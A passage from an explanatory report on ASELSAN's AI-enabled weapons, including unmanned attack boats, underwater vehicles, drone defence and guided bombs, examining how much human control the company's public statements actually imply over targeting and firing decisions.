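| Links | Satellite, radio, sound, optional fibre-optic cable | Satellite, radio, sound | "Multi-layered", without details |
| Claimed AI or vision functions | Finding its position and detecting targets from images | Finding its position and detecting targets from images | Navigation, obstacle avoidance and target detection from images |

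One person can operate KILIÇ 10. An unmanned boat can launch KILIÇ 200, whose intended targets include ports, offshore energy sites and seabed infrastructure, according to *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (2026), a sponsored Naval News article. TUFAN has a claimed top speed of more than 50 knots, so it could cross its full range at 35 knots in under six hours.

ASELSAN claims swarm functions for all three, meaning that several vehicles coordinate to carry out a shared task. Its description of TUFAN's is the most detailed, and says the boats can split into sub-groups so that some scout while others attack. To do this, each boat needs information on what the others have found and which targets they have taken. ASELSAN has not published the number of boats in a swarm or what happens when they lose contact. Ozberk noted that TUFAN's degree of autonomy, control arrangements and sensors are not public either.

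### Why links matter more under water

TUFAN can stay in radio contact for its whole journey unless an enemy jams it. A submerged KILIÇ cannot, because seawater conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. The depth at which a wave has lost 63% of its strength is roughly

d = 1 / √(π *f* μ σ)

where *f* is the frequency, μ the magnetic permeability of water and σ its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in the sea. At one megahertz, d is 25 centimetres. After 2.5 metres the wave has about one twenty-two-thousandth of its original strength. Satellite navigation uses frequencies more than a thousand times higher, and its signals fade within a centimetre or two.

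Sound travels much further but is slow, at about 1,500 metres a second. If KILIÇ 10 sends a message from the end of its 10-mile range, the reply takes at least 25 seconds to arrive. A ship moving at 20 knots covers about 250 metres in that time. Acoustic links also carry too little data over such distances for live video, so an operator could at best receive short messages. An underwater swarm has the same problem and would have to rely on brief signals or a plan made in advance.

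The optional cable solves this for KILIÇ 10. It carries video quickly and without radio, so an operator could in principle watch the whole attack. Yaylali lists the cable only for this smaller vehicle. KILIÇ 200 can travel ten to twenty times as far, and for most of that distance it must either run submerged on its own or come up to use its satellite link.

Water blocks infrared light, so the thermal and infrared cameras on KILIÇ 200's periscope work only above the surface, where an antenna also works. If the vessel finds a ship with those cameras, it could probably send the picture to an operator before attacking. The software operates without contact with an operator during the submerged journey and perhaps in the last moments of the attack, when the underwater camera can see only a short distance. Whether a person must approve the attack between those two stages depends on ASELSAN's design,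 since either arrangement is physically possible.

### Delivered, demonstrated and announced

ASELSAN has delivered many of the older weapons to which it is now adding AI. It has supplied more than 560 SMASH naval guns to 18 countries since 2006, which is evidence for the gun but not for the AI. SMASH 300, the version with the AI functions, was still an early prototype in September 2026, when ASELSAN fired it at small drones and ground targets at Karapınar in central Türkiye.

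Steel Dome is partly in service. With the arrival of SİPER, each altitude layer has at least one weapon in the inventory, Anadolu Ajansı reported in July. But ASELSAN signed another contract worth €1.47 billion that month, and deliveries under a €780 million contract from June will run from 2028 to 2032, according to DonanımHaber's *ASELSAN’dan 780 milyon euroluk dev hava savunma anlaşması*. Having one weapon at every altitude is therefore far from covering the country. Akyol called the network a "continuously evolving concept" in Fiorenza (2026), *Aselsan sees Steel Dome evolving into broader nationwide air defence architecture*. The announcement of the July contract gave only a total price, so it does not show which of HAKİM's AI functions the armed forces already use.

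By 2025, DERİNGÖZ's customers were the Turkish navy, whose next minehunters will each carry two, and the oil and gas industry, which ordered the shallower-diving version.

The attack vehicles are further behind. TUFAN went into the water in August 2026, and its builder, the ARES shipyard, said it had completed sea trials. ARES did not say where the trials took place, how long they lasted or which systems they covered. A boat can pass sea trials that test only its engine and hull, while a person steers it by remote control. Ozberk reported that neither company had at that point announced an order, a production quantity or a date for entering service.

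Akyol has been more optimistic. In May he told Defense News that everything ASELSAN had presented "could realistically be in inventory by 2027". At the Euronaval exhibition near Paris in November, he said TUFAN would soon join the armed forces' inventory but gave no date, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN, sivil gemilerin savunmasında yeni nesil çözümleriyle Fransa'da EURONAVAL'da öne çıkıyor*. He made no such prediction for KILIÇ, but said "smart software" guides it for up to 200 miles.

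The 2027 date is plausible for TUFAN because it is a small, expendable boat, and Akyol said that ASELSAN designed many of the new systems around commercial components. The date is less convincing for KILIÇ, which has to navigate without satellite signals and has had no announced sea trial. Entering the inventory would not show that the boats are autonomous, since a navy can accept boats that an operator steers by radio and receive the swarm software years later. In December ASELSAN and the Chilean state shipbuilder ASMAR unveiled another unmanned boat, KAUX (Singsit, 2026, *Aselsan, ASMAR unveil jointly developed KAUX USV in Chile*).

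No independent test results are public for the AI functions of any of these systems. The company ran the demonstrations at Gölbek and Karapınar itself, and reporters had only its account of how the software performed. The METU researchers published how many false alarms per minute their drone detector gave on thermal video. A buyer of DRONEDEF would need to know the false-alarm rate for the whole system, how often it misses a drone, and how both rates change in rain, over a city or near birds.

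## What the company says about human control

Most of what ASELSAN has said publicly about who decides to shoot at a drone comes from three interviews Akyol gave between October 2025 and July 2026. He did not set out a general rule in any of them. In some statements he described a person making the decision, and in others, software.

| Interview | Subject | Description | Who seems to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
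| Hill, October 2025 | TOLUN-IIR glide bomb | "Man-in-the-loop" target updates | A person |
| Hill, October 2025 | ASELSAN's platforms in general | "Autonomous decision-making" | Software |
| Hill, October 2025 | KORKUT 100/25 gun | "AI-powered target detection and engagement" | Unclear |
| Shephard, late 2025 | Steel Dome | Adjusts its defensive posture autonomously | Software |
| Shephard, July 2026 | Air defence C2 | Automatically evaluates threats and assigns a response | Software |
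| Shephard, July 2026 | DRONEDEF | Operators select the response | A person |

"Autonomous decision-making" is the broadest and least informative of these phrases. Hill had asked which business processes AI would speed up, and Akyol began his answer with a sentence about weapons before turning to savings and office software. He did not say which decisions he meant, and the phrase could cover both pointing a radar at one part of the sky and opening fire.

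"Engagement" is also ambiguous. Akyol may have meant that KORKUT's software aims the gun and times the burst, or that it also fires. His description goes further than Anadolu Ajansı's account of the naval gun SMASH 300, in which all of the AI functions come before firing.

The claim about Steel Dome's posture is Shephard's paraphrase, but Akyol's own words nearby are just as bold. He called the network "self-improving" and said it would grow "smarter and more capable over time". Posture could mean which radars are switched on and which batteries are on alert, and software could manage both without firing anything. Akyol did not say whether engineers would make the improvements or the network would change its own behaviour in service. If engineers collect data, retrain the software and test it before release, people still approve each change. If the network changes itself, operators may be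 supervising a system that no longer acts as it did in their training.

### The data link on TOLUN-IIR

The clearest case of human control in the interviews is TOLUN-IIR, a 250-pound (113 kg) bomb that glides up to 43 nautical miles (80 km), guided by inertial and satellite navigation. An infrared camera in its nose then finds the target. An operator can redirect the bomb in flight through the two-way data link that Akyol described to Hill.

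Apart from restraint, the link can be used to update the target's position during the glide. Without an update, the bomb could miss a moving target. At an assumed average speed of 800 km/h, the full glide takes six minutes, and a vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers five kilometres in that time.

A link lets a person intervene, but that does not necessarily mean the bomb needs a person's approval to attack. That depends on what the bomb does when no message arrives, whether because an enemy has jammed the link or because the operator is busy. It could continue to the last target it received, or steer away and crash somewhere harmless unless the operator confirms the attack. Akyol's description fits both designs. In either case, a person made the first decision by choosing a target and releasing the bomb.

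If the bomb continues after release unless the operator intervenes, the operator is on the loop, even though ASELSAN calls the arrangement "man-in-the-loop". The company may therefore use the term for any system that a person can still influence. A buyer who thinks it means that nothing happens without approval could be mistaken.

### Two descriptions in one interview

In its July 2026 interview with Akyol, Shephard wrote in summary that operators select the response according to the type of threat, the surroundings and the priorities of the mission. Akyol made a similar point in his own words when he said that Steel Dome "allows operators to employ" jammers, lasers and interceptors. He also said that ASELSAN's systems enable operators to "decide first and act first".

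The statements are consistent if the software proposes a weapon and a person approves it. Shephard's introduction supports this reading, since it lists "advanced decision-support systems" among the technologies that Akyol expects to shape drone warfare. But a person who approves every shot is a man in the loop, and Akyol had said that it was "increasingly difficult for conventional man-in-the-loop systems to react" in time. He may have used "conventional" to mean older systems in which people also search the screen, identify the drone and work out which weapon can reach it. An operator who only has to approve the software's choice can react much faster.

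The company's statements also fit a system in which people set the rules beforehand and then supervise. A commander could tell the system to jam radio-controlled drones, use microwaves against drones controlled by cable and never fire the gun towards the town. The software would then apply those rules to each drone. Operators would still "select" the response according to threat, surroundings and priorities, but hours before the attack. This reading explains the remark about speed better, and it means that no person decides on the individual shot.

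ASELSAN may well offer both arrangements and let the customer choose, as it already does for one jammer carried by drones. Its 2025 slides, *Unmanned Vehicle (UxV) Solutions for Naval Warfare*, list "automated/operator controlled jamming" among that jammer's features, along with the same choice for identifying the source of a signal. If HAKİM or DRONEDEF has a similar switch, Akyol's statements are all true, each for a different setting. It would then be important to know which setting the Turkish military uses and who has the authority to change it.

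### The argument from speed

The strength of Akyol's argument about speed depends on how far away the defender detects the drones. Suppose one operator must approve every shot and needs *t* seconds for each. If the defender detects the drones at distance *R*, has to start shooting by distance *r*, and the drones fly at speed *v*, the operator can approve

*n* = (*R* − *r*) / (*v* *t*)

shots in time. The table uses ten seconds for each decision, which is an assumption, and one kilometre for *r*.

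| Attack | Time available | Shots one operator can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Drones at 30 m/s, detected at 10 km | 300 seconds | 30 |
| Drones at 30 m/s, detected at 2 km | 33 seconds | 3 |
| Cruise missiles at 250 m/s, detected at 10 km | 36 seconds | 3 |

If DRONEDEF detects drones at its claimed range of 10 km, one person could approve a separate shot at each of 30 slow drones. The argument is much stronger when hills or buildings hide the drones until they are close, or when the attackers are missiles. It is also stronger if the drones scatter late and earlier decisions no longer apply.

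Two of ASELSAN's technologies weaken the argument that fast attacks require automatic firing. If software detects, tracks and ranks the drones in a second or two, the operator has more time to decide whether to fire. A microwave weapon that disables 51 drones at once, as EJDERHA did in November, needs only one approval for the whole group. The speed of an attack is therefore a good reason to automate the steps before firing, but it justifies automatic firing only when approval would come too late.

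Automation has a long precedent in those cases. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself. Such a system defends a known place against objects heading towards it, which limits what it can hit by mistake. Mistakes are still possible, because friendly aircraft also fly towards their bases when they return.

A person in the loop does not remove that danger either. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted this. Critics of autonomous weapons cite such cases to argue that operators do not have real control if they have neither the time nor the information to disagree. Supporters of automation reply that a tired person under attack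 may judge worse than software. Both points suggest that "man-in-the-loop" is not a sufficient description of a safe system. A buyer would also need to know what the operator sees and how many seconds there are to refuse.

### Boats sent to find a target

The argument from speed is much weaker for TUFAN, a boat that ASELSAN's customer sends to strike a ship. The attacker chooses when to start, and the boat could spend hours on the way. At 50 knots, it would travel less than 800 metres during a 30-second wait for approval. Speed does matter in the last moments, when the boat has to dodge gunfire, but a person or machine has already chosen the target by then.

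In the 2025 naval slides, ASELSAN states that attack boats could also strike "critical facilities and infrastructures" reachable from the sea, such as bridges and oil and gas terminals. A bridge does not move, so a person has plenty of time to decide whether to attack it.

The better argument for autonomy at sea is that vehicles may lose contact with their operators. ASELSAN's specification for its unmanned vehicles includes operation where communications are denied, and a submerged KILIÇ may be out of reach for most of its journey. A customer could deal with this by approving the target before launch. That works reasonably well for a bridge, although the person approving the attack can't know who will be on the bridge when the boat arrives. It works less well for a ship, because one hour after approval, a ship sailing at 20 knots could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles of its earlier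 position. The vehicle would have to find the ship again and tell it apart from others, so its recognition software would determine which ship it hits, even though a person had approved the attack.

ASELSAN has also simulated attacks by groups of boats, and the slides describe AI-based methods for engaging a target together. The approach is "decentralized", which normally means that the boats coordinate without a central controller, so the group can continue if it loses contact with the shore. ASELSAN gave the target its own AI agent, presumably so that it would try to escape or defend itself. The results are graphs of hits and of the probability of loss, including the hit ratio for four boats. They measure whether an attack succeeds against a target already known to be hostile, but not how often the boats would choose the wrong ship.

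ASELSAN's case for unmanned vessels has four themes, including autonomy and "human-machine collaboration." The common design for its boats includes a control station and portable consoles. Its attack concept shows eight boats, a drone, a target and a control centre. Operators in the control centre might approve each strike, or they might only launch the boats and watch. As with TOLUN-IIR, the equipment would let a person intervene, but ASELSAN does not say that the boats must wait for human approval.

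### The engineers' article

In September 2026 ASELSAN published an article on guidance systems in a series called "Strategic View from the Pens of Engineers". It covers the company's bombs and how wars are changing. Like Akyol, the engineers rank networks and data above platforms, according to Hür Haber's *ASELSAN geleceğin savaş konseptini ilan etti* (2026). They describe a shift from operations that depend on large numbers of people to a hybrid structure in which people, AI and autonomous systems work together, and from central command to distributed command, which gives more initiative to those in the field.

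Distributed command is an old military idea that shifts some decisions from headquarters to junior commanders on the spot, not to machines. It can strengthen human control, because the person who decides is closer to the target. The hybrid structure does involve machines, but the news summaries of the article do not explain how people and software would divide the work.

The engineers were more definite about the weapons. Memleket's *Konya'daki Dev Test ASELSAN Makalesinde* reports their argument that, with guidance kits, precision depends on the munition rather than the aircraft that carries it. ASELSAN is also developing a swarm capability that could let several munitions coordinate and attack different targets at the same time. Kalaycı (2026), in *ASELSAN'dan Modern Güdüm Sistemleri Geliştirme Hamlesi*, adds that the company expects guidance systems to become more autonomous and flexible,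 and lists air defences, bunkers and electronic warfare systems as targets.

This would be a change from the company's laser-guided kits. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a laser spot that a person, or a camera under a person's control, holds on the target. The person can move the spot while the bomb is falling. With a group of munitions, the operator might assign each one a target before launch, approve a list of targets and let the munitions divide it, or mark an area and let them search it. The first option leaves the operator about as much control as today, and the last leaves very little. None of the three summaries covers which of these ASELSAN is building or who approves a strike.

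Memleket also describes tests at Karapınar in front of officers from more than 15 countries. F-16 jets and Akıncı drones dropped munitions that hit an armoured personnel carrier, a tank and targets moving at 50 km/h. The hits are evidence that the munitions were accurate against targets ASELSAN had set out on its own range, but not that they could choose correctly between a tank and a tractor.

### Company policy and international rules

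Akyol did not mention a company policy on weapon autonomy in any of the three interviews, and the naval slides do not refer to one. In its board report for 2024, ASELSAN defines operational risks as those that arise from errors and negligence in its own activities. Its examples include production, supply chains, staff, information technology, natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Strategic risks include growth, market share and technological change. The risk that a weapon attacks the wrong target while a customer is using it does not fit easily into either category.

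The *ASELSAN Elektronik Sanayi ve Ticaret AS 2024 Sustainability Report* has 189 pages and would be a natural place for such a policy. A catalogue summary lists emissions, staff, energy, water and waste, but it is so short that it could easily omit a page on AI. ASELSAN may also have rules in its ethics code or contracts, or it may leave the matter to its customers. Armed forces write their own rules on when to open fire, and a manufacturer that sells to many countries has a commercial reason to offer several settings. But the manufacturer still decides which settings exist, and whether a vehicle that loses contact turns back or attacks.

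International rules do not yet settle how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. Türkiye abstained in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on these weapons by 152 votes to 4. On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. In the meantime, the existing laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, whatever technology they use. If drafting takes the full two years, the text will be finished in late 2028, after Akyol expects ASELSAN's new attack vehicles to be ready for service.
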